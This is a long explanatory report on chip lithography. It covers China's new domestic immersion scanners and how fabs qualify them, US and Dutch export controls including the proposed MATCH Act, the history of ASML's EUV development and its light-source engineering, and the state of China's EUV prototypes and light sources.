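ASML's planned increase for 2027 is about twice Aishengna's entire planned output. The ASML specifications are Tom's Hardware's figures for ASML's flagship immersion machines. The 2.5 nm overlay is looser than the under 1 nm that heise online reported for ASML's best scanners. The two figures probably measure different things, because overlay is tighter when one machine prints both layers than when each layer is printed on a different machine.

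Supplier delays are one reason for the low output in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Many critical components come from Japan, so Aishengna's plan for 2027 depends partly on whether Japan keeps selling to it. Aishengna has not disclosed which parts it imports, but the laser and the optics are the most likely. Three foreign companies make more than 80% of the world's 193 nm lasers, and one of them, Cymer, belongs to ASML. The Chinese supplier RSLaser has a prototype suited to 65 and 90 nm machines. Even ASML buys all its projection optics from the German company Zeiss, and it has told investors that it could hardly do business if that supply ended.

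The first machines were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT. Potkin, citing The Information, expected deliveries later in 2026, and Potkin's own source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. But two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five and that fabs were validating them. It is unclear whether those five include the machines Yuliangsheng reportedly delivered in 2025. By early December neither Aishengna nor its customers had published any results.

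### What it takes to qualify a scanner

A fab has to qualify a new scanner before using it to make products. Engineers first connect it to a track, the machine that coats wafers with resist and develops them after exposure. The two must match mechanically and thermally, so fabs usually buy them together. Engineers then print test patterns for weeks and check whether line widths, defects and overlay stay within limits.

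Matching the new scanner to the fab's other machines is harder. Every lens slightly distorts its image in its own way. If an ASML scanner prints one layer and a Chinese scanner prints the next, the two distortions have to match to within a few nanometres, or the layers will not line up, even if each machine performs well on its own. The fab may also have to recalculate the corrections on its masks to suit the new optics.

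The next test uses real products. The fab divides a batch of wafers, uses the new scanner to print one layer on half of them, and compares the yields of the two halves. Each comparison takes about three months because that is how long a wafer spends in the fab. A fault that shows up only in finished chips may require a design change and another round. SMIC's reported schedule, from first tests in September 2025 to production use in 2027 at the earliest, leaves time for about five rounds. Even then, the scanner must run around the clock for months without stopping too often.

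Chinese fabs had little reason to qualify a domestic scanner while they could buy from ASML. Qualification uses up engineers' time and wafers that the fab could have sold. If the fab catches a printing error before etching, it can strip the resist and expose the wafer again, but after etching the wafer is usually lost. An unreliable scanner also holds up the fab's other equipment, which together costs far more than the scanner.

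Chipmakers elsewhere are just as cautious. Nikon has decades of experience and working immersion machines, yet it sold only 11 of them in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. SMEE had the further problem that it needed customers to find and fix faults that appear only in heavy use. Until it fixed them, fabs had good reason to buy from ASML.

Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Lithography's localization rate was only 18% in 2025, mostly for older chips and packaging. A guaranteed customer gives Aishengna the production experience that SMEE lacked, although fabs can also meet the quota with other kinds of tools.

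### How much a small fleet could print

Twenty scanners could matter a good deal if they worked. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process without EUV needs about 19 multipatterning masks up to the second layer of wiring, against about 10 with EUV. Suppose that the whole wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. The number of wafers one scanner can support in a month is then:

wafers per month = wafers per hour × hours in use ÷ 40

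An ASML flagship running at its rated 330 wafers per hour for 80% of a 30-day month would support about 4,750 wafers. A Chinese scanner running at 100 wafers per hour for half the month would support 900, so 20 of them would support 18,000. Nikkei's sources put China's current output of advanced chips at a similar level, under 20,000 wafers a month. To go from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, China would need another 17 ASML flagships or 89 of the slower Chinese machines. These figures are only rough, because the 40 exposures per wafer and the Chinese machine's speed are guesses, and real fabs fall short of rated speeds.

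Even with poor overlay, SMIC could use the domestic scanners for the N+3 wiring layers that need only one exposure and keep its ASML machines for the finest layers. This is probably how domestic scanners will first add to China's supply of AI chips, and it could happen well before one can make a 7 nm chip by itself. AI Futures Project's median date for a commercially viable Chinese scanner that can make 7 nm chips is 2035.

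### The scanners China has imported and can still buy

The Dutch overlay limit of 1.5 nm keeps ASML's newer immersion scanners out of all of China. The limits on older models apply only to named companies, so a Chinese fab that is not on a restriction list can still obtain a machine such as the NXT:1980i. ASML introduced that scanner in 2015, seven years after the model the Financial Times compared with Yuliangsheng's.

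The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that restrictions on named companies let some sales through. State-owned enterprises provided 69% of the five largest toolmakers' revenue in China in 2024, so a restricted fab and an unrestricted one may both be controlled by the state. The committee also found that Lam Research, an American toolmaker, may have shifted sales from restricted companies to newer ones the US government had not yet listed. Even after restricting SMIC in 2020, the US Commerce Department kept granting licences to supply it.

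The number of immersion scanners in China is not public, but recent sales give a rough minimum. The committee found that China bought more than half of the immersion systems ASML sold in 2024, which would be over 65 machines at ASML's usual 130 a year. China accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025. Since it buys no EUV machines, its share of immersion machines was presumably at least as high, which adds more than 40. China therefore probably imported over 100 in two years, in addition to those it already had. Many of them make memory or older chips, and SMIC cannot simply take them over.

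China's buying from ASML has slowed. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that China accounted for about 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026.

### What losing servicing would do

All of China's most advanced chips come from ASML scanners that need regular servicing. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) lists repairs, software updates and training among the services that China would lose in a cut-off. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said that the company can service most of its machines in China but already cannot use American spare parts that fall under export controls.

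The scanners would keep running at first. Over time the lasers and other parts would wear out, and without proper recalibration the overlay would drift. Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market, according to Tom's Hardware, and they could strip some machines to repair others. Output would probably decline gradually. If scanners are the bottleneck and their uptime falls from 90% to 70%, a fab loses 22% of its output. N+3 would be affected most because it has the least room for overlay errors.

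### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would tighten the limits on sales and servicing. Members of both chambers introduced it in April 2026. The House version would ban the sale and servicing of immersion scanners anywhere in China. It would also set stricter rules for SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and the memory-chip maker YMTC. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, after which the United States could apply its own controls to their companies' machines.

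The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April. In July its supporters moved to attach it and two other measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

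*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. By then, negotiators had replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get US permission. The effect would depend on how freely the US government gave that permission.

The MATCH Act is not law as of 5 December 2026. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for more than half a century, and the president has to sign it. If the president signs it at the end of December, the 150 days will run out around the end of May 2027.

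The Dutch government is trying to stop the MATCH Act. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported in November that the government had called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December and has since announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. That would be most of ASML's business in China. The company expects China to provide about a fifth of its 2026 revenue, which it forecasts at €43 to €45 billion.

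Critics often object that such controls push China to develop its own machines faster. The House committee replies that Beijing already gives this work top priority and that its toolmakers may be unable to absorb more money. The committee may be right about funding, but it overlooks the fabs. Fabs that can still buy an NXT:1980i have little reason to help debug a worse machine, and a nationwide ban would give them a reason. However, Japan could slow Aishengna down by restricting parts as well as complete machines, as the committee recommends.

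## How ASML developed its EUV machines

EUV light cannot pass through the glass lenses and water of an immersion scanner like Aishengna's, and even air absorbs it. ASML therefore needed a new kind of light source, mirrors in place of lenses, a mask that reflects light, and a vacuum around all of them. The company started work in 1997. One of its research leaders predicted that volume production would start in 2006, but the first phones with EUV chips went on sale in 2019.

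### From tin droplet to printed wafer

ASML makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. A generator pushes out a thin jet of tin, which breaks into tiny drops that merge in flight into larger ones, 20 to 30 micrometres across. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* describes the sources that Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues had built for ASML by 2017, which produced 50,000 droplets a second, about 1.5 mm apart. Each droplet has to arrive within 2 micrometres of its target, a tenth of its width or less. The blast from one droplet pushes on the next, so a more powerful source needs faster droplets with more space between them.

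A carbon dioxide laser of more than 20 kW hits each tin droplet twice. A weak first pulse spreads the tin into a wider, thinner target that fills the beam. The main pulse turns that target into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project. The plasma emits light at many wavelengths, but the scanner's mirrors can use only a narrow band around 13.5 nm. The conversion efficiency, which is the share of the laser's energy that comes out as light in this band, is about 1% without the first pulse and 5% with it.

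A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and focuses it into the scanner. It sits so close to the plasma that tin and fast ions would soon ruin its surface without protection. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber slows the ions and reacts with stray tin to form stannane, a gas that pumps can remove. The hydrogen also absorbs up to 20 or 30% of the EUV light. By 2017 collectors had lasted more than 100 billion pulses, which is about 23 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. The early target for the most critical parts of the source was 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years.

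Inside the scanner, more mirrors shape the light, direct it onto the mask and shrink the reflected image by a factor of four. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and even a good one reflects less than 70% of the light. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that each mirror's shape and smoothness must be accurate to within about 0.1 nm, less than the width of an atom.

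The mask is a mirror too, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. VerWey puts the tolerance for its reflective coating at 3 nm. A small bump buried in the coating can distort the reflection, and the scanner then prints the same fault on every wafer.

Many materials, including the resist on the wafer, release gas in the vacuum, and this gas can leave a film on the mirrors. ASML had to reconsider which materials it could use and how to clean them, even for parts that had worked well in its older machines.

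The wafer sits on a stage that carries it through a narrow strip of light to print one field, a rectangle of up to 26 by 33 mm. The stage has to move quickly from field to field without spoiling the overlay. Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner (2009) gave ASML's overlay targets as 7 nm for its first EUV demonstration machine and 3.5 nm for its first production model.

The resist comes last, and today it typically receives a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon from an immersion scanner, so the same dose contains far fewer photons, about 20 per square nanometre. A more sensitive resist would let the scanner run faster on less light, but with fewer photons, random differences in where they land would make the edges of the lines rougher.

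### How source power limits throughput

The time needed to expose one wafer is:

exposure time = dose × wafer area ÷ power at the wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 700 cm², so exposing it at a dose of 30 mJ/cm² takes 21 joules. If a 600 W source, close to the output of ASML's best current machine, sends its light off 11 mirrors that each reflect 70%, about 2% of the light, or 12 W, would reach the wafer. The exposure should then take 1.8 seconds, and the scanner could print 2,000 wafers an hour.

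Real scanners are about nine times slower, mostly because far less light gets through. Fomenkov and colleagues calculate that a scanner processing 100 wafers an hour needs about 0.55 W at the wafer, which requires a 200 W source. About 0.28% of the source's light therefore reaches the wafer, a seventh of the mirror calculation's estimate. Mirrors reach their best reflectivity only at the ideal wavelength and angle, and the scanner probably loses more light at its apertures and in the remaining gas. About one watt in 36,000 of the laser's power ends up in the resist.

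At 0.28%, a 600 W source needs about 13 seconds per wafer. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* reports that ASML plans a 1,000 W machine that can process 330 wafers an hour, 50% more than today. Today's best is therefore about 220 an hour, or one every 16 seconds. The other 3 or 4 seconds go on moving the stage between fields and swapping wafers. If the losses and the stage time stay the same, throughput depends on source power like this:

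| Source power | Exposure per wafer | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 W | Nearly 13 minutes | 5 |
| 100 W | 76 seconds | 45 |
| 250 W | 31 seconds | 105 |
| 600 W | 13 seconds | 220 |
| 1,000 W | 8 seconds | 320 |

The estimates are close to ASML's figures of 125 wafers an hour at 250 W (probably with a lower dose) and a planned 330 wafers an hour at 1,000 W. The planned machine, due in 2030 or later, will use 100,000 droplets a second and three laser pulses per droplet.

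Whether EUV was economical therefore depended on source power. A scanner with a 10 W source can print excellent lines, but it processes only five wafers an hour, too few for any chipmaker to afford to use it in production.

### Twenty years to the first complete scanner

In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, showed colleagues the first images focused with EUV light, but they did not believe him. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* explains that he used a new kind of multilayer mirror reported by the researchers Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee. The same year AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government, whose reviewers replied that chips would never need features as small as 100 nm.

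Chipmakers had no immediate use for EUV, and in 1997 an American industry task force ranked it fourth among the possible successors to DUV, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. The Department of Energy had just stopped paying for EUV research at its national laboratories. Intel, which had already approved $200 million for EUV in 1992, organised a consortium called EUV LLC to keep the researchers together. The members committed $250 million to the laboratories, which built a working prototype. The consortium hoped to have a machine ready for fabs in 2004.

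ASML began its own programme in 1997 and joined EUV LLC two years later. In return, it promised to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. Hacker says in *How ASML took over the world* that nobody enforced the promise. The US government kept Nikon and Canon out because it feared Japanese competition.

In 2001 ASML assigned what Hofman calls a small group with modest resources to build a prototype scanner. The project grew to a peak of about 250 researchers, engineers and managers across ASML and its partners, according to DSPE (2006), a Dutch society of precision engineers. The optics were the hardest part at first. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, says the research gained momentum once Zeiss showed that it could make the mirrors. In August 2006 (ASML, 2008), ASML shipped its two demonstration machines,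 one to the research centre IMEC in Belgium and one to a college in Albany, New York. Evertiq reported at the time that Zeiss had met all the key specifications for the machines' optics.

Demand was weak for most of this period. Chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001, and chipmakers cut their research budgets. Engineers also kept finding ways to print finer lines with DUV, which made EUV less urgent. By 2005 the remaining problems were so hard that one conference speaker predicted nobody would ever make a profit from an EUV wafer. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, closed its advanced lithography programme that year after spending about $1 billion on it.

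### Thirteen years from demonstration to product

The demonstration machines processed about four wafers an hour. They made plasma with an electrical discharge, a method ASML later replaced with a laser. ASML also tried liquid xenon as the fuel before settling on tin, according to AI Futures Project.

In 2009 ASML planned to ship a pre-production machine, the NXE:3100, in 2010 and its successor, the NXE:3300B, in 2012. The first would print 60 wafers an hour and the second 125. Semiconductor Digest reported that the 60-wafer target assumed a light source of more than 100 W and a resist that needed an exposure dose of only 10 mJ/cm². ASML shipped the first NXE:3100 to Samsung on schedule, but in 2011 its source produced about 10 W.

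Fomenkov and colleagues describe how they raised that figure. In the first design, each droplet acted as a mirror at one end of the laser, so it completed the laser and set off the pulse automatically as it crossed the beam. But the engineers could not control the shape of the pulse, and stray reflections limited how much energy the laser could store. They replaced this design with a small laser that produces a well-shaped pulse and a chain of amplifiers that strengthens it. They then added the initial pulse that spreads the droplet before the main pulse hits it.

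| Date | Laser power on the droplet | Conversion efficiency | Usable EUV power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 kW | 0.8% | 10 W |
| 2013 | 12 kW | 2.5% | 50 W |
| Early 2016 | More than 20 kW | 5% | 210 W |

The 2013 and 2016 results come from development machines, and customers got the same power later. Usable power rose 21-fold in about five years. The laser became roughly two and a half times as powerful, and the conversion efficiency improved sixfold. Much of the remaining gain came from steadier pulses. In 2011 the source needed a reserve of about 45% of its power to even out differences between pulses, because the total dose may vary by no more than about 0.5%. In 2013 it needed a reserve of 30%.

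ASML shipped the NXE:3300 in 2013, a year late, and its first sources produced just over 40 W by the middle of 2014. They eventually reached 100 W, which by the calculation above would allow 45 wafers an hour with a modern resist. ASML reached 125 wafers an hour only with a 250 W source, at least four years later than planned. Benschop recalled that customers at an industry conference "practically crucified us" over the missed targets.

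The machines also kept breaking down. Peter Wennink, then ASML's finance chief, told investors that reliability had become a bigger concern than power and that the tool needed to work 75% of the time. Hacker describes how ASML and TSMC set themselves a goal of processing 500 wafers a day for a month. This was hard to reach even though it allowed for a lot of downtime, since a 100 W machine that never stopped could process about 1,000 a day. Engineers from the two companies redesigned the droplet generator to make droplets about half the size, which still produced the same amount of light. The smaller droplets left less tin on the collector, so it needed replacing less often.

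An ASML manager interviewed in TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips* dates the turning point to 2016, when the machines met customers' requirements for productivity and performance. Customers began to install the NXE:3400B, the first model for high-volume production, in 2017. They spent billions of dollars on EUV fabs in 2018 and sold the first products in 2019, and TSMC started 5 nm production in 2020. Part of that last delay arose because chipmakers also had to develop masks, resists and design software for EUV, and test each change on real wafers.

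### Who paid for it

ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. ASML works unusually closely with both. It owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, which works exclusively for ASML, and Trumpf's vice chairman has called the two firms a "virtually merged company". Relying on these partners let ASML use skills they had spent decades acquiring, but it also meant that ASML could develop the machine only as fast as its slowest supplier.

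For years Cymer, a company in San Diego, supplied the light source. Intel put $20 million into Cymer in the early 2000s to keep the work going. In late 2012 ASML offered to buy the company for $2.5 billion, and completed the purchase the following year.

ASML was short of money itself by then. It had taken orders for EUV machines in 2001 at $15 to $20 million each, but by 2010 a machine cost $120 million. In 2012 it asked its largest customers to invest. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each. Together they received 23% of the company. All three customers needed the machines, and no other supplier was close to having one. By some estimates, the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014, five years before anybody sold a product made with it.

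Intel, which paid the most toward EUV over three decades, gained the least from its early start. It fell behind with its own manufacturing processes and did not start using EUV in production until 2023.

### Why Nikon and Canon stopped

Nikon and Canon led the lithography market in the mid-1990s, and Nikon at least had the technical skill to make EUV optics. Nikon (2004) announced that it saw "no major hurdles" and would launch an EUV system by 2006. It did build EUV machines. At a 2012 symposium, its engineers reported that they could set the errors in their optics to within 0.03 nm of a target (*Nikon's The Future of 450 mm and EUV Highlighted at LithoVision*).

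The same engineers explained why they would not sell an EUV scanner yet. The available sources produced less than 10 W, but production needed more than 100 W. Mask blanks had about 100 times too many defects, and chipmakers had no adequate tools for finding them. Nikon called EUV "non-viable" for high-volume production at that time. ASML faced the same problems, and its source was no better in 2011, but unlike Nikon, it could pay to fix them.

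Nikon had less money because it had backed too many other technologies. It worked on electron beams and on scanners with 157 nm light, and gave up on both in 2005. The 157 nm machines needed lenses of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that is expensive to polish and cracks when it heats up. ASML had dropped its own electron-beam venture in 2001, and on the advice of Burn Lin, a TSMC researcher, it concentrated on immersion. Its immersion scanners sold so well that they changed who could afford EUV. Silicon Semiconductor gives these shares of lithography machines shipped:

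| Company | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikon | 41.6% | 27.8% |
| Canon | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| ASML | 22.4% | 57.0% |

VerWey says that Nikon left EUV development in 2011, but Nikon's *Immersion Extension and the Transition to 450 mm Highlighted at LithoVision* shows it still doing "fundamental" EUV work in February 2013, so 2011 was probably when it gave up on a commercial machine. By 2013 Nikon was counting on immersion scanners for larger, 450 mm wafers, which the industry never adopted. Nikon sold 84 chip lithography machines in the year to March 2012 and 40 the year after. Nikon (2014) admitted that its earlier scanners may have been less attractive than its competitors', and that it had to earn more to pay for further miniaturisation. It had also only recently stopped trying to make nearly everything itself.

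Canon dropped out of EUV development sooner, by 2009. It had invested heavily in X-ray lithography until 2001. It chose nanoimprint instead, which presses a patterned stamp into the resist and so needs no EUV source or mirrors. Canon began researching nanoimprint in 2004, according to R&D World, and bought the American nanoimprint company Molecular Imprints in 2014. By then it was selling only older types of scanner and had no immersion business to support anything as expensive as EUV. Nanoimprint has had trouble with defects, overlay and speed. *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon* (van Gerven, 2025) cites an analysis by SemiAnalysis that found several problems with no clear solution.

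American policy also contributed. The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that the government had prevented strong competition in EUV by refusing to let the consortium license its technology to Japanese suppliers. Access to the consortium's patents would have helped Nikon and Canon, but it would not have given them a 100 W light source, which ASML did not get from the consortium either.

### How many of the years were unavoidable

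Forecasters use ASML's history to estimate how long China will take to develop EUV machines, so it matters how much of ASML's development time went into engineering. The last column below is a rough judgement of how long each stage would have taken with ample money, eager customers and no dead ends.

| Period | Main obstacle | Time taken | Hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1997 | Finding backers | 11 years | 2–3 years |
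| 1997–2006 | Mirrors and a complete scanner | 9 years | 6 years |
| 2006–2010 | A source that could be made more powerful | 4 years | 2–3 years |
| 2010–2016 | Source power and uptime | 6 years | 4–5 years |
| 2016–2019 | Chipmakers' own processes | 3 years | 3 years |

On these figures, ASML and its customers could have finished in 15 to 17 years from 1997 instead of 22. Almost all of the 11 years before 1997 went to persuading people, since Kinoshita had already focused an image at the start of that period.

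The six-year estimate for a complete scanner comes from the consortia's plans in the late 1990s, which allowed at least three years for research and three more for a commercial tool. Those plans were optimistic, so six years may be too few. ASML's team was small until some time after 2001, and more people would probably have helped. However, Zeiss had to learn to make and measure mirrors smoother than anything it had made before. In 2008, *Extreme UltraViolet Lithography*, by Benschop, Banine and colleagues, still listed imaging alongside the source as a critical problem.

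The light source is harder to judge. ASML lost time on xenon, on electrical discharges and on the first laser design. That laser still had some use, because it was simple enough to ship in 2010 and let chipmakers start learning to use EUV five to seven years before production machines arrived. It is also unclear whether more money would have made the source's power rise much faster. Power increased fivefold between 2011 and 2013, while Cymer was still independent, and about fourfold in the three years after ASML bought it. The money may have mattered more for keeping the work going than for speeding it up.

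Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. Testing whether a collector lasts a year takes a year, and a chipmaker waits about three months to see how a change affects finished chips. A new entrant that already knew which designs had worked would have fewer to try, but it would still have to run these tests.

New entrants can also learn least from published research about the light source, the part ASML struggled with most. VerWey counted the research papers cited in the standard history of EUV and found comparatively few on the light source, possibly because the companies kept that work secret. Published sources explain that tin works better than xenon and that two pulses work better than one, but ASML and Cymer have mostly not published how to keep 50,000 droplets a second on target for months.

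## China's EUV programme

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a secret project in Shenzhen whose staff include former ASML engineers. The team completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. By December it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

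### The Shenzhen prototype

The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor. ASML's most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tonnes. The Shenzhen team failed to match that size, then made the prototype many times larger to get more power. Reuters' sources called it crude but good enough for tests.

The prototype's optics are its weakest part, because the team has struggled to get mirrors as good as Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, a state laboratory, made the machine operational by working out how to bring the EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

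China has therefore produced EUV light and sent it into an optical system, but there is no public evidence that it has printed a pattern on a wafer. Reuters reported only that there were no working chips, while Tom's Hardware wrote in the summer of 2026 that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer. Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) called it a light source rather than a scanner. ASML's 2006 demonstration machines could already expose wafers, so on the public evidence the Chinese prototype is less advanced than they were.

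The project has recruited mainly Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. One of them received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Government documents show that a wider recruitment drive, which began in 2019, offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Two current ASML employees said that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

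ASML can do little about this because European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees, and courts abroad may not enforce its confidentiality agreements. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with government support.

Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Their knowledge probably helps more with the light source than with the mirrors. ASML owns Cymer, so its staff include people who understand the light source and how it fits into the scanner, but much of what Zeiss knows about polishing the mirrors never reached ASML. One would therefore expect a team recruited from ASML to build a prototype with a working source and poor optics.

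The team gets parts by stripping older ASML machines and buying components from ASML's suppliers second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Auctions in China were selling older ASML equipment as recently as October 2025. That equipment was presumably DUV, since ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. Any EUV-specific parts must then have come from elsewhere. Tom's Hardware mentions separate reports of a prototype that was built around an intercepted Cymer light source and has not made any chips either.

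About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who puts a component back together gets a bonus. The work teaches them how parts fit together, but less about how the manufacturer achieved the tolerances. Second-hand parts may be enough for a prototype, but series production needs suppliers who can make every part repeatedly.

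The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across the participating companies and state institutes. Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, describes a similar role for Huawei in DUV, where it backs suppliers and connects them with chipmakers such as SMIC. Those connections should help get a new scanner into a fab for testing, which SMEE found very difficult. But secrecy may reduce the benefit, because Huawei keeps its teams apart and few employees know what the others are working on. ASML, by contrast, solved some of its worst problems, such as tin on the collector, by having its engineers work closely with TSMC's.

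### What is still unconfirmed

Reuters based its account of the prototype on a few anonymous sources. Huawei, the Changchun institute and several government bodies did not respond to its questions. Zeiss and Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. The project has published no figures for the machine's power, resolution or overlay. Asia Times notes that the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, mocked Reuters for being anxious about China's progress but did not deny that the laboratory existed.

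Huawei has since confirmed the general aim. Richard Yu told foreign journalists at a meeting on 29 September 2026 that China was developing EUV machines, and Huawei published a summary in October, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). In his reported remarks, Yu did not confirm the Shenzhen machine or Huawei's part in building it.

The role of Lin Nan, the best-known recruit, is also unclear. Reuters calls him ASML's former head of light source technology. Asia Times describes him as a scientist at ASML's research division from 2015 to 2021. It found no public information linking him to Shenzhen or Huawei's programme. He led a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months, and he moved to Beihang University in October 2025.

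Some earlier claims have already proved wrong. In March 2025 Chinese media reported that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen, with a light source from the Harbin Institute of Technology, optics from Changchun, and SMEE in charge of assembly. Reports from the same month said trial production would start in 2025 and mass production in 2026. No primary source confirmed those dates. The Dongguan and Shenzhen reports may describe the same programme, since the Changchun institute appears in both.

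### Three Chinese light sources

Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China would have made meaningful progress if its light source had enough power, ran reliably and did not cause too much contamination. Outsiders can judge three Chinese light sources by these criteria, but nobody has confirmed which of them, if any, the Shenzhen machine uses.

Lin's team fires a solid-state laser at tin, whereas ASML uses a carbon dioxide laser. China already makes many solid-state lasers for industry, and a columnist quoted by Asia Times argues that this route also avoids patents on carbon dioxide systems. In a March 2025 paper, the team reported a conversion efficiency of 3.42%. ARCNL, a Dutch research centre, had reached 3.2% in a comparable experiment in 2019. Lin's team believes 6% is possible in theory and puts the commercial standard at 5.5%.

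By this measure, Lin's source falls between ASML's sources of 2013 (2.5%) and early 2016 (5%). Lin's laser also delivers enough energy per pulse, up to 600 millijoules, compared with 400 for a 20 kW laser that fires 50,000 times a second. But it fires too slowly. Firing 600-millijoule pulses 50,000 times a second would take a 30 kW laser, and the one in the experiment is about as powerful as those used to remove tattoos. If Lin's team could keep the same efficiency with a 20 kW laser and lose no more light than ASML did, the source would deliver roughly 110 to 140 W to the scanner, enough for 50 to 60 wafers an hour.

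The Harbin source, from a group led by Zhao Yongpeng, vaporises tin with a laser and then passes a high-voltage current through the vapour to create the plasma, so it needs a less powerful laser than ASML's source. Chinese media put its output at around 100 W, compared with close to 600 W for ASML's. Analysts cited by Asia Times doubt that physics will allow the method to produce much more power. ASML stopped using electrical discharges after its first demonstration machines.

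The third light source is the only one its makers have shown in public. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company that came out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, displayed it at an industry fair in October 2026. It uses a laser and tin droplets, as ASML's does. Langdao showed it away from the popular chip hall, and its staff turned down interviews, according to 自由時報's *用於7奈米以下製程！中國工博會上海新創廠商展出EUV樣機* (2026). They did tell a Shanghai newspaper that 90% of the system was domestic, that it could be used for exposure tests and that mass production was three to five years away (上观新闻's *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*).

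王动 (2026) writes in *厚度决定速度* that this was the first time China had assembled the laser, droplets, collector, vacuum system and controls and run them together. If the Shenzhen prototype was running in early 2025, that claim can be true only of machines shown in public. 王动 lists power, stability and customer validation as the remaining gaps.

Langdao's website lists a low-power model, the FlintNano, with a 1,000 W laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) notes that nobody has verified that this was the machine at the fair, and that Langdao does not state where it measured the light. The location matters because ASML's figures are for light that has left the collector and is entering the scanner. ASML's sources of 2011 to 2016 delivered only a sixth to a fifth of the plasma's usable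 light to that point.

Langdao's 15 W appears to be the power at the plasma, before the collector. HardverFokusz's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives the conversion efficiency as above 2%. At 2%, a 1,000 W laser produces 20 W of EUV light at the plasma. A collector that caught all of it would reflect less than 70%, leaving under 14 W, so the 15 W could be the power after the collector only if the efficiency were well above 2%. ASML's 2011 source produced about 64 W at the plasma.

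If mirrors caused all the light loss inside the scanner, a wafer would need about 70 seconds of exposure with a 15 W source and 10 seconds with a 100 W source. Real scanners lose about seven times more light, so the table uses ASML's actual losses and a dose of 30 mJ/cm².

| Source | Reported result | Where measured | Exposure per wafer if measured at the scanner | Exposure per wafer if measured at the plasma |
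|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan | 3.42% efficiency | At the plasma | No power published | No power published |
| Harbin | About 100 W | Not published | 76 seconds | 6 to 8 minutes |
| Langdao | Over 15 W | Probably at the plasma | 8 minutes | 40 to 50 minutes |
| ASML's best | About 600 W | At the scanner | 13 seconds | – |
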